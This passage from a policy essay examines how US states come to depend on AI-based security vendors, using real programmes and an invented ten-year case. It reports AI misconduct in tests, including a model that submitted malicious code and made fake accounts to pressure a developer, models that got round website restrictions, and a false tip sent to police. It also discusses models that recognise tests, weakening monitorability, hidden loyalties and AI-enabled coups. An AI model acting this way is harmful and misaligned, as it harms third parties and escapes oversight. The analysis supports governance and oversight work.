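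A later trial in Norway did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the AI and 27.2 per cent after its removal, not a significant change. The less experienced doctors did better with the AI, but did not clearly keep the improvement without it. With so few doctors, the trial could have missed a moderate decline.

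These results may understate the risk for a SOC. A doctor with an AI assistant still performs the whole colonoscopy and looks at the same images. But if a security product closes most alerts by itself, analysts may never see the routine cases they used to learn from. However, a state can give its analysts regular practice on recorded attacks, which is easier to arrange than practice on patients.

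### Can tests show what an AI will do?

Closed-source software is hard for a government to check because only the vendor can read its code. Christopher Marcum, a former White House policy official, criticises the government's reliance on it in FedScoop's *Closed-source software makes for a bad government IT outlook* (2026). Reading an ordinary program's code can reveal faults. For example, an engineer who compared the two relevant parts of CrowdStrike's software could have spotted the mismatch that caused the 2024 outage.

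The code of an AI model reveals much less. It mostly describes how to multiply and add billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts through training. The model's behaviour depends on those weights, and nobody can reliably predict from them how the model will treat a particular alert. Even a government with all the code and weights would have to learn about the model mainly by running it.

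Few states could do this well for the most advanced models, but some have specialists who can. The British government set up the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023, and it had studied more than 30 advanced systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute tests leading systems before and after release and looks for weaknesses in their safeguards. These tests can show, for example, that a model is able to break into a certain kind of network, or that it misbehaved in a certain situation.

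Passing tests is weak evidence that a model will never misbehave. If a model makes a serious mistake with probability *p* on each alert, its chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 3/*n*. So after 1,000 perfect tests, a state could be fairly confident that the error rate was below 0.3 per cent. In a security operations centre that handles 1,000 alerts a day, that would still allow an average of up to three serious mistakes a day. The calculation also assumes that the test alerts resemble real ones and that the model treats them the same way.

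Developers cannot yet guarantee that their AI systems will always behave as intended, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model that recognises a test may behave well partly for that reason. It might behave equally well in use, but the test can't establish that, so good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model may have recognised the test.

Bad behaviour is also harder to interpret when a model suspects it is in a simulation. After Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a UK AISI test, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The researchers therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to believe that nothing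 is real.

Testers can also examine the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, or the activity inside it. After interviewing 25 experts, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues concluded in *Loss of Oversight* that the foundations of current methods are likely to erode unless developers act to preserve them. Seven months later, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that monitoring depends on were already weakening, some faster than they had expected.

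Most of this research concerns general-purpose models on long tasks. A state can test an alert-sorting product more easily, because it can replay past attacks on its own systems in the normal stream of alerts, where the model would have few clues that they were tests. But the results apply only to that version of the product with those settings. A public institute's report on the underlying model would not cover the vendor's instructions to it, the state's own data or later updates.

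The state also has to be careful about where its evidence comes from. If the product misses an intruder, it raises no alert, and the vendor's dashboard shows no intrusion. An auditor who reviews a random sample of closed alerts can find attacks that the AI wrongly dismissed, but not attacks that it never flagged. The AI's written explanations don't solve this either, because the system that reached the verdict also wrote them, and models can give invalid reasons for what they do.

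To check the product, the government needs some information that doesn't pass through it. The government could keep network logs from another source, or pay a separate team to stage harmless attacks. If the team stages 20 attacks and the product reports 17 of them, the government can see from the team's list that the product missed three.

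## How could this unfold in one US state?

Few counties could stage attacks to test their security product, because many have no security staff. Some states therefore run whole-of-state programmes that supply shared security tools to state agencies, counties, cities and schools. This also protects the state, because an attacker who breaks into the network of a county that administers a state benefit may be able to reach the state's network.

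Tennessee's chief information officer, Darby (2026), told Congress in May 2026 that several local governments had no monitoring of their computers when they joined the state's programme. Darby also said at the hearing that rural communities were committed to better security but "don't have the manpower" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *ICYMI*, 2026). Managed and automated products would therefore be critical for them.

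### New York, North Dakota and Mississippi

New York began a $30 million programme in July 2022 that gave counties and five cities CrowdStrike's EDR product for free. Insurance Journal reported that the state hoped to save money by consolidating licences. Paul Lutwak, who ran IT for Madison County, said that "no single county can do what the state can do", according to StateScoop's *New York's cybersecurity operations center rolls out endpoint service to locals*.

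By 2023 all five cities and more than 50 of the 57 eligible counties had joined, and the service covered more than 40,000 computers. GovTech's *New York State's Local Cybersecurity Support Sees Strong Uptake* reports that members got three free years and had to give the state access to their EDR logs. The state uses the logs to warn other possible victims and to respond faster when a member asks for help. Rochester had a three-person security team, so an attack outside working hours might have gone unnoticed until the next business day. The city already ran the same product on its servers, and the state's offer let it cover its other computers too.

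The programme has kept growing. Colin Ahern, New York's director of security and intelligence, told Congress at the same hearing as Darby that it now covered 102,806 endpoints. The state chose the product and can see the logs of nearly every county, so most of the power that shifted in New York went from the counties to the state, though CrowdStrike gained a much larger customer.

North Dakota relies more heavily on one vendor. It had used firewalls, which filter the traffic entering and leaving a network, from the US company Palo Alto Networks for more than a decade. In 2019 and 2020 it spent about $11 million building a SOC around the company's tools, according to North Dakota Information Technology's *Project Closeout Report* (2020). Palo Alto trained the analysts, and vendor consultants helped develop new procedures. The project met all its goals and cost slightly less than planned. When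 the state asked participants what could have gone better, one wanted "more internal meetings within NDIT [the state's technology department] without PA [Palo Alto]". This is only one comment, but it suggests how a helpful vendor can come to be present for most of a customer's decisions.

The state then extended its shared tools to schools, public colleges and local governments, which had managed their own security. In 2024 it replaced its SIEM with Palo Alto's. StateTech's *State Agencies Seek a Streamlined, Actionable View of Risk* (2026) reports that fewer than ten people now respond to about 70,000 cases a year. Chris Gergen, the state's CISO, said they could not do this without the automation they had built on the platform.

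If each case took half an hour by hand, the 70,000 cases would take 35,000 hours, or a year's work for about 20 people. If the automation failed, the team would have to handle only the most serious cases.

Palo Alto Networks' *North Dakota IT safeguards citizens with integrated, AI-driven security operations*, which is marketing material, says the state expanded its protection from 20,000 endpoints to 250,000 without adding staff. The software resolves 60 per cent of incidents by itself, and Palo Alto's own experts look for intruders on the state's networks and are on call for emergencies. By this account, the state gets both its tools and some of its expertise from one company. The material also mentions that North Dakota has a red team, a group that stages attacks to find weaknesses, so the state has at least one source of evidence besides its vendor.

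Mississippi's health department lets Palo Alto's software disconnect a computer before anyone has reviewed the case. The department has a small security team and no round-the-clock security operations center, so staff decide later, possibly hours later, whether to reconnect the machine. Jarad Stout, the department's IT security officer, told StateTech that the software often does "90% of the work for you" and that the department still wants a person involved. StateTech belongs to CDW, a technology reseller that also provides the department's incident response service, so the magazine had little reason to look for dissatisfied customers.

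### State budgets and federal grants

Some states are making these choices with less money. NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers, and the consultancy Deloitte began surveying CISOs in late October 2025 and heard from every state, Washington, D.C., and one US territory. Their *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity Study* found that eight states had cut their cybersecurity budgets, whereas none reported cuts in 2024. Only 22 per cent of CISOs said their staff had the necessary skills, down from 47 per cent. About 61 per cent of states outsource at least some SOC work, down from 76 per cent, so not every state is handing more of its monitoring to vendors.

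About a fifth of the CISOs said their states were moving towards a whole-of-state approach. One said that analysts often have to ask local officials for approval before they act, and that the state would "have to learn to trust automation" and let people review automated actions afterwards. Another expected the state's SOC to gain more authority over local governments' computers. Some complained that vendors were switching on AI features in products that agencies already used, before the state had assessed the risks. These are individual answers, but many states face the same pressures.

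Federal money helped start many of the local programmes. The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which Congress created in 2021, was worth $1 billion, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders renew call for cyber grant program's renewal* (2026). Its original four-year run ended in September 2025. The House Committee on Homeland Security says Congress extended the legal authority for the grants to 30 September 2026, but MeriTalk reported that the programme had no new funding as of May.

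The House passed a longer renewal in November 2025, but the bill stalled in the Senate. A coalition of state and local associations then asked for $300 million for one year, according to *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities* (Quinlan, 2026). After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, Bennie Thompson, the incoming chair of the House homeland security committee, promised to extend the programme. *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) adds that the Department of Homeland Security, which administers the grants, is running on stopgap funding until 11 December.

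The uncertainty matters because EDR is a subscription. Tennessee used most of its grants, which totalled about $21 million, to help local governments, and secured 89,684 of their endpoints. Darby warned that these governments would lose EDR and other services if the money stopped. A county in that position has a strong reason to accept whatever the state or a vendor offers for free. Many states could not easily take over the cost. *States confront growing cyber gaps as critical infrastructure threats rise, report finds* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that 73 per cent of state CIOs include critical infrastructure in their whole-of-state plans, but only 31 per cent have budgeted to protect it at the local level.

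A non-profit source of help has also become weaker. The Center for Internet Security's Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) used to provide free monitoring and other services to 18,000 organisations, but it lost part of its federal funding and began charging for membership. In July 2026 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) said governments could use the cyber grants to buy individual products through such organisations, but not memberships that bundled several services (SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026)). Governments can now spend the grants on MS-ISAC membership too, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*. But a county that joined might still have got CrowdStrike's product, since MS-ISAC also offered it to members.

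On its sales page *Consistent security for whole-of-state*, CrowdStrike offers to help states with the federal grants and promises savings from "removing redundant tools". It says 43 of the 50 states are customers, though a state may count as a customer without using CrowdStrike everywhere.

### Ten years in an invented state

The state of Calder and everything that happens in it are invented. It has 60 counties, 60,000 state and local government computers, and a cybersecurity budget of $15 million a year. All its officials are honest and reasonably competent.

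In the first year, ransomware spreads through Calder's driver licensing offices on a Friday night. Nobody is monitoring the systems, and the offices stay closed for nine days. The governor orders the technology department to start monitoring every agency round the clock within 60 days. The agencies would prefer to improve their own tools over the next year, but the governor wants to prevent a second attack. The state's CISO takes over the power to choose security products from the agencies.

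The CISO has 60 days and almost no money. A vendor offers its AI-based EDR product free for six months, with engineers to install it, much as Microsoft did for federal agencies. The CISO wants to test three products side by side, but that would take four months. The vendor's engineers install the product on 4,000 laptops and write most of its first rules, so they know the system better than any Calder employee. In its third week, the product stops a real attack.

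In the second year, the chief procurement officer holds a competition for a statewide contract. The vendor wins, partly because its product already works on Calder's network. The procurement officer considers approving three products and letting each county choose, but that would raise the price from $40 to $55 per computer, adding $900,000 a year, and few counties have anyone who could compare the three. The counties get good protection free, and the state now decides what runs on their machines.

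The legislature cuts the cybersecurity budget by $750,000 in the third year. The CIO covers the cut by cancelling Calder's separate SIEM, which costs $1 million a year, because the vendor's bundle already includes log storage. An engineer suggests keeping a second copy of the logs for $200,000 a year. The CIO instead spends the money on more secure logins for teachers, since stolen passwords are a bigger danger that year. The vendor now holds the only full record of what its product sees and does.

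In the fourth year, an intruder gets into a school district's network at 2 a.m. The state's analyst calls the district for permission to disconnect its servers, but nobody answers for 40 minutes, and by then the intruder has encrypted them. The CISO then turns on automatic isolation for every computer in the programme. Staff want to exempt hospitals, water plants and emergency call centres, but Calder has no reliable list of those machines and compiling one would take five months, so the CISO plans to add the exemptions later. The software can now take a public service offline without human approval, and the vendor can change the criteria for doing so through an update.

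The product handles most alerts well, so analysts have less to do. In the fifth year, the governor's budget director leaves five of the 14 analyst posts vacant and spends the $600,000 saved on nurses. The CISO asks to keep two of the five posts so that staff can practise working without the product. The budget director sees little reason to pay people to do by hand what software already does. The vendor's analysts take over the night shift, and Calder loses much of its own knowledge of its network as staff leave.

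The contract expires in the seventh year, and the procurement officer invites bids. The winner must take over all 60,000 computers within 90 days to avoid a gap in protection. No rival believes it can do this, so only the incumbent bids, and it raises its price by $2 million a year. The procurement officer could extend the old contract for a year while a rival runs a pilot in five counties, but the CISO doesn't have enough staff to supervise one. Paying the higher price is also cheaper than switching, so Calder, which has lost most of its power to negotiate, signs for another five years.

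In the ninth year, a faulty update causes the product to mistake emergency dispatch software for malware and isolate computers in six call centres. The CISO had never added the exemptions. Staff can release the machines only through the vendor's online console, which is very slow because other customers have the same problem. Dispatchers work on paper for five hours. A new governor orders the state to leave the vendor within a year.

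The move runs into trouble. Calder has 1,900 custom rules and automated responses, and the people who wrote most of them have left. Exporting the logs takes four months. On some old dispatch computers, the new agent crashes if the old one is still running. In the sixth month, ransomware hits a county that has removed the old agent but not finished installing the new one.

The governor could continue the move more slowly, but that would cost $22 million over three years, almost a year and a half of Calder's cybersecurity budget, and more counties might suffer attacks in the meantime. To keep the public safe, the governor cancels the move in the tenth year, which shows the vendor that Calder cannot credibly threaten to leave.

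### How much control does Calder have left?

The test for capture is whether Calder can inspect, overrule and replace the product in time without relying on the vendor. Suppose "in time" means within a day to inspect any decision, within an hour to reverse a mistake at an emergency call centre, and within a year to replace the product.

| Can Calder do this in time? | Year one | Year five | Year ten |
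|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect within a day | Yes. The separate SIEM keeps its own records. | Partly. Staff can search the logs, but only in the vendor's cloud. | No. Few staff can interpret the logs without the vendor's analysts. |
| Overrule within an hour | Yes. The product recommends actions, and staff carry them out. | Usually. Staff can release a machine through the vendor's console. | No. Releasing the call centres' machines took five hours. |
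| Replace within a year | Yes. The product is on 4,000 laptops, and the old antivirus is still installed. | Probably, for about $12 million. | No. It would take three years and $22 million. |

At year five, Calder is locked in, and how much control it has depends on its relationship with the vendor. Its staff can normally search the logs and reverse most mistakes, but in a dispute the vendor could close the account and cut them off from both the logs and the console. By year ten, Calder is captured. It needs the vendor's help even when there is no dispute, although its legal powers are the same as in year one.

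### Where could Calder have stopped?

Refusing the free trial would probably not have prevented dependence, because Calder needed protection quickly and could have become just as dependent on a product it had paid for. Turning down the statewide contract would have left the counties with more choice, but some might have had no protection.

Keeping its own copy of the logs was the cheapest precaution Calder missed. The copy would have cost $200,000 a year, about 1.3 per cent of the cybersecurity budget, and given Calder evidence that the vendor couldn't alter or withhold. It would also have spared Calder the four months of exporting logs when it tried to leave the vendor. It would not have helped the call centres, where staff needed a way to reconnect their computers.

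The list of critical machines would have helped them. The CISO could have turned on automatic isolation for office laptops immediately, then for other machines as staff identified them. The remaining servers would have been less protected against intruders for up to five months. But at the call centres, the faulty update would probably have produced only a warning that a dispatcher could have ignored.

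Keeping two analysts to practise without the product would have cost $240,000 a year. They could have documented the custom rules, tested the product with staged attacks, and supervised a pilot when the contract came up for renewal. The practice would also have made it easier for them to notice automation bias in their colleagues.

The procurement officer could have started preparing for the renewal 18 months early and given the winner a year to take over. Rivals might then have bid, and even a losing bid would have put pressure on the incumbent's price.

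The logs and the two posts together would have cost $440,000 a year, while the incumbent later raised its price by $2 million. These numbers are invented, so we cannot conclude from them that such precautions are always worth the money. But the officials who rejected the precautions would have had to pay for them immediately, and most of the benefit would have gone to their successors.

### Evidence that capture is not inevitable

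Utah uses Google's platform to collect and search its logs and a product from the security company SentinelOne to protect its endpoints, so its security tools do not all come from one vendor. Phil Bates, the state's CISO, told StateTech that Google's platform took less than 30 days to introduce. Searching a day's logs took about eight hours on an earlier system and now takes 30 seconds. The software scans the logs for malicious code and can open a ticket for an engineer, who evaluates the risk.

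Even with this arrangement, Utah can't leave either company at will. The state often sends Google 10 terabytes of data a day. If it kept everything at that rate for five years, it would have more than 18,000 terabytes to move. But Utah has some experience changing products, since it has tried other tools and replaced ones that couldn't handle its data.

New York has expanded its own staff as well as its use of automation. Its SOC grew by a third in 2025, to 65 analysts. In an account published by NASCIO (2026), the state says it is moving the SOC to a "next-generation toolset". The account doesn't name the new supplier, so it is unclear whether the move will reduce New York's reliance on its current vendors. It does show that a large programme can change its tools while operating. North Dakota also changed its SIEM, but it chose a company whose products it already used.

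Small counties do benefit from the state's managed EDR service. Ahern described two similar intrusions in 2024. A county with the service detected and contained the intrusion and repaired the damage in 37 minutes, while a county without it took about two days. Ransomware incidents reported to New York fell from 14 in 2023 to none in the first four months of 2026, even though governments were reporting more incidents overall. Ahern was asking Congress for money, two intrusions are too few for a reliable comparison, and other changes may have reduced ransomware. Even so, a city like Rochester clearly gains from having somebody watch its computers at night.

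New York estimates that the shared services saved counties and other local governments more than $19 million over three years. A county that refused the offer because it wanted to stay independent would have had to pay for its own product or go without one. It might have paid more for the same product and had less bargaining power than the state.

None of this evidence shows that New York, North Dakota, Mississippi or Utah is captured. Calder's early decisions resemble ones that real states have made for good reasons, but nothing like its failed attempt to leave its vendor has happened in any of the four.

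## Who could gain control, and how much harm could follow?

When Calder's staff could not reconnect its call centres, the cause was an accident and the vendor's engineers were trying to fix it. Nobody else had taken control. But if a customer cannot inspect, overrule or replace a product, somebody with worse intentions could also use it. That could be an employee of the vendor, a government with legal power over the vendor, a hidden owner or an intruder. The AI inside the product might also act in ways that nobody intended.

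### The vendor's managers and staff

A vendor's managers can legally use their position by setting prices, dropping features or refusing to renew a contract. Most have a strong reason not to attack a customer, because their company would probably lose all the others. An employee acting alone may care much less about the company's future.

In December 2020 a senior developer at Ubiquiti, an American maker of network equipment, used his access at work to copy gigabytes of the company's confidential data. According to US prosecutors, he changed the company's logging to hide the theft and then joined the team responding to it. While on that team, he anonymously demanded a ransom of nearly $2 million from the company. After FBI agents searched his home, he posed as a whistleblower and gave journalists a false account of the breach, and Ubiquiti's share price fell by about 20 per cent. In 2023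 a court sentenced him to six years in prison.

He wanted money, and his employer suffered most of the damage. An employee of a security vendor with similar access might be able to reach customers' computers, and might be on the team those customers call for help. A vendor can reduce this danger by requiring two people to approve each update and by sending it to a few machines first. These precautions do little against managers who act together, and customers usually have to take the vendor's word that the precautions are in place.

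### The US order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its strongest model. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for selected organisations working on cyber defence. Three days later the US government ordered the company by letter not to give either version to any foreign national in any country, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both versions for everybody. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

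Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor problem, since weaker models could find the same flaws. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and a government that learns that a powerful hacking tool's safeguards can be bypassed has good reason to act fast. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants them to use a transparent process set out in law.

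The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Access to Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

The interruption probably did little damage, because the new models had been available for only three days and customers could still use Anthropic's older ones. But customers could do almost nothing about the interruption. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

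As part of the settlement, Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases but stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them and a large amount of computing power. A foreign ministry that used Fable 5 to check its own software would have had no say in these terms, even though the filter could interrupt its work. Moving to another American company might not have helped, because Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

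A similar order would now affect security products more directly, because some have included Mythos 5 since August. An EDR product might have to switch to a weaker model or turn off some functions. A US state would be better protected than a foreign government, because it can sue in US courts and has members of Congress to speak for it. But American customers also lost access in June, although the order was not aimed at them.

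### The International Criminal Court's email

A government can also put legal pressure on a single official. In February 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss provider.

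Microsoft denies that it stopped or suspended its services to the court, and says it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. Both versions could be true if Microsoft kept serving the court as a whole while someone cut off one account. It is not publicly clear who cut off the account or who decided to. Later in 2025, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source German product, which suggests that the court took the risk seriously.

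Buyers cannot always foresee that a supplier's nationality will matter. In the 2010s many African states chose Chinese companies to build their mobile networks, and Huawei alone built an estimated 70 per cent of the continent's 4G networks. Gorsky (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* that this choice was rational at the time, because the Chinese companies built faster and offered finance that Western competitors would not match. In Gorsky's view, it became a liability only when American companies later began restricting access to the strongest AI for cyber defence, along lines that favoured US allies. The argument doesn't depend on any known attack through Huawei's equipment.

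### A hidden owner: Crypto AG

A government may also be wrong about who owns its supplier. For decades, the Swiss company Crypto AG sold many governments cipher machines to keep their messages secret. In 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company. Greg Miller (2020) reported this in The Washington Post's *The intelligence coup of the century*, drawing on the two agencies' internal histories.

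The agencies had Crypto AG sell weakened machines to many of its customers, so that American and West German codebreakers could read their messages. More than 120 countries used the company's equipment over the years, including Iran, India and Pakistan. Most of the company's employees did not know who owned it. The BND left in the early 1990s because it feared exposure, but the CIA carried on until 2018.

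The secret survived even when customers became suspicious. In 1982 Argentina came to believe that its Crypto machines had helped Britain in the Falklands War. An expert from the company went to Buenos Aires, blamed an older device, and assured the Argentines that their main machine was still unbreakable. Argentina relied on the vendor's word about the safety of its own product and kept buying. The Soviet Union and China, which distrusted the company's Western connections, never became customers.

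Crypto AG is the best evidence that someone can secretly control a security product for decades and use it against governments. But the two agencies mainly used it to listen, and more drastic uses would have risked exposing a very valuable secret. They also couldn't use the machines to shut down a customer's systems remotely, whereas the owner of a modern EDR product could. However, outside researchers now examine popular security software closely, and a hidden owner would have to keep them from noticing anything odd for years.

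### An intruder: the 2023 theft of officials' email

In May 2023 hackers linked to China began reading the email of senior US officials through Microsoft's cloud service. They had obtained a digital key that let them pass as legitimate users. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, investigated the theft and published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* in 2024. The board counted 22 organisations and more than 500 people among the victims, including the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

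The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. It blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft and said the company's security culture needed an overhaul. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers got the key.

Microsoft had not noticed the theft either. The State Department discovered it in June through an alert its own analysts had written for unusual mailbox access. The alert relied on detailed logs, which the department had only because it paid extra for the G5 licence that Microsoft was promoting to other agencies. An agency with the cheaper licence might not have detected the same intruder. After the theft, Microsoft gave many more customers these logs at no extra charge.

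An intruder who breaks into a vendor can reach many of its customers at once, which makes vendors attractive targets. The SolarWinds attack showed this in 2020, when as many as 18,000 customers installed a software update that the attackers had tampered with, although the attackers then broke into far fewer of them. In both cases the intruders seem to have wanted information. Intruders who gained control of an EDR vendor's console could also disable machines, but doing so would reveal their presence.

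The State Department's discovery also shows how valuable a customer's own experts are. By its ninth year, Calder had lost most of the people who could have written an alert like the department's.

### The AI itself

An AI might do damage even if nobody has taken control of it. In October 2026, UK AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of Mythos 5's behavior in AISI's cyber tests that July. The model had to retrieve protected data from a small simulated network. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) called this a serious incident, though it caused no real-world harm.

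Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) reported that problems also emerged in tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges, according to its technical paper, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

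The test conditions were unusual because the testers had allowed the models to use the internet, and Mythos 5 ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) adds that an error in the instructions had ruled out the intended solution, so the model could hardly succeed within the rules. Anthropic still called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", meaning that the model had not reliably respected its limits. Anthropic says newer models began the same attack far less often when it replayed the situation.

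Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes smaller incidents in more ordinary settings, in which Claude worked around restrictions on real websites, including some that belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic considers the effects of these cases minimal, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

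Even the developer can have trouble finding such actions afterwards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic found three cases when it searched about 141,000 records of its tests. The fourth dated from January, but Anthropic found it only in August, in records that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. A state with a small SOC could not search nearly that many records.

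Woodward and Rogoyski object to the idea that AI models "go rogue". They argue that when OpenAI's models reached another company's systems, the models were doing what people had told them to do. They say that talk of rogue machines obscures human failures, such as turning off safeguards without properly sealing the test environment. This is a fair point about responsibility, and better containment would have prevented most of these incidents, but it doesn't fully explain the models' behaviour. In simulated repeats of the July test, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked even when it would say, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but less pronounced results in other companies' models.

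The model in the July test was pursuing its assigned task and need not have wanted power. For a government, the more immediate worry is an AI that exceeds its authority while doing its job. For example, to stop an intruder as quickly as possible, a security model might isolate a hospital server that staff had exempted.

### Could control of AI help someone seize power?

The AI researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) describe a far worse outcome in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They observe that anyone who wants to seize power has always needed other people's help. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can leak a plan or quietly fail to carry it out. If AI systems did these people's work, a small group might be able to take over without their consent.

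Goodwin and Salem use an example from Trump's first term to show what a government could lose. A career civil servant revealed the administration's attempt to withhold military aid from Ukraine, and impeachment proceedings followed. An AI system might have processed the same paperwork without objecting.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are especially worried about hidden loyalties. Someone with enough access at an AI company could train a model to behave normally in tests while secretly serving that person's interests. AI companies increasingly use their models to help build new ones, so the loyalty could carry over to later models. Eventually the government and the armed forces might rely on systems that share it. The plotter would not need to control every system, since small military forces have carried out successful coups when the rest of the army stood aside.

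A hidden loyalty in a security product could be extremely hard to notice. The model might sort alerts correctly for years and ignore only those caused by the plotter's own activity. Ordinary testing would be almost useless, because a state could run a million tests without including the one situation in which the model behaves differently.

A deeper audit might do better. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model itself and its training data succeeded. The fourth team failed because it could only use the model as an ordinary customer would. A state that buys a finished product is usually in the fourth team's position. However, there is no public evidence that any government uses a model with a secret loyalty.

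The other danger is exclusive access. If a few executives or officials had a much stronger model than anyone else, they could use it to plan, persuade people and break into networks while their opponents had weaker tools. Restrictions on access can begin for good reasons, as they did with Mythos. But the organisations that received Mythos included rival companies and, soon, several government agencies, so they were not the small circle that Davidson and colleagues fear. Davidson and colleagues recommend this kind of sharing, so that several institutions have the strongest systems and can monitor each other.

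### What control of cyber defence would add

A plotter who controlled a government's cyber defences could read officials' messages, because endpoint agents run on the computers officials use to write to each other. The plotter could learn from these messages who was suspicious, who might be persuaded and who had something to hide. The plotter could also disable systems at a chosen moment, because the feature that disconnects an infected laptop from the network can also disconnect a police headquarters or the offices of one political faction.

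The government would also be relying on the plotter's own tool to detect all this. Ordinary intruders have to avoid or defeat the security product, but someone who controlled it could suppress its alerts and, at least if the government kept no other records, erase the evidence.

Spying would be much easier to hide than sabotage. Crypto AG's owners read other governments' messages for decades, but people notice within minutes when their computers stop working. A plotter could still disguise the cause of an outage. After CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024, officials might well assume for the first few hours of an attack that another bad update was to blame.

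### Why a seizure of power would still be difficult

The ability to turn off every computer in a government would not by itself let someone run the country. They would also have to want to take over, and nobody in the cases above was trying to. Ubiquiti's developer wanted a ransom, and the intelligence agencies and hackers wanted information. Someone attempting a takeover would also have to hide the plan from colleagues at the vendor, outside researchers and the government's other security tools.

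The plotter would then need power in the physical world. Soldiers and police would have to obey, or autonomous weapons would have to take their place. Courts, banks and foreign governments would have to accept the new rulers or be unable to stop them. Opponents would also have to fail to organise effective resistance.

That last condition depends heavily on communications. In *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of military coups, Naunihal Singh argues that officers tend to join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to make their victory look inevitable, often by taking over a broadcasting station. Control of government networks could serve the same purpose but would leave many other channels open. During Turkey's 2016 coup attempt, soldiers seized the state broadcaster, but President Erdoğan addressed the public by video call, on a phone that a journalist held up to a television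 camera. Crowds came out to oppose the soldiers, and the coup had collapsed by the next day.

Hacking alone may also have limited effects. Lennart Maschmeyer (2021) argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* that cyber operations usually disappoint because speed, powerful effects and control over those effects work against each other. Attackers who move quickly have less time to learn how a system works and may not get the result they want. A vendor or its hidden owner would avoid part of this problem because the product is already installed and has the access rights it needs. But they could not be sure what would happen if they disabled thousands of systems at once, since even the government might not know which services depend on which machines.

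Taking over one US state would be especially difficult. Someone who controlled Calder's security product could lock the state's dispatchers out of their computers, but could not make its judges or state troopers follow orders. The federal government would still have its own networks, courts and armed forces. The plotter could disrupt an election by locking county staff out of the voter lists, but nearly all US votes leave a paper record that officials can count by hand. A national government would be more vulnerable, particularly if its army was already divided and its courts were weak.

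Sceptics can add that fear of a coup could make a government less safe. Woodward and Rogoyski note that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions, and a competent vendor can help correct those failings. A county that turned down good protection because its vendor might one day overthrow the government would stay exposed to common intrusions to avoid the very rare danger of a coup.

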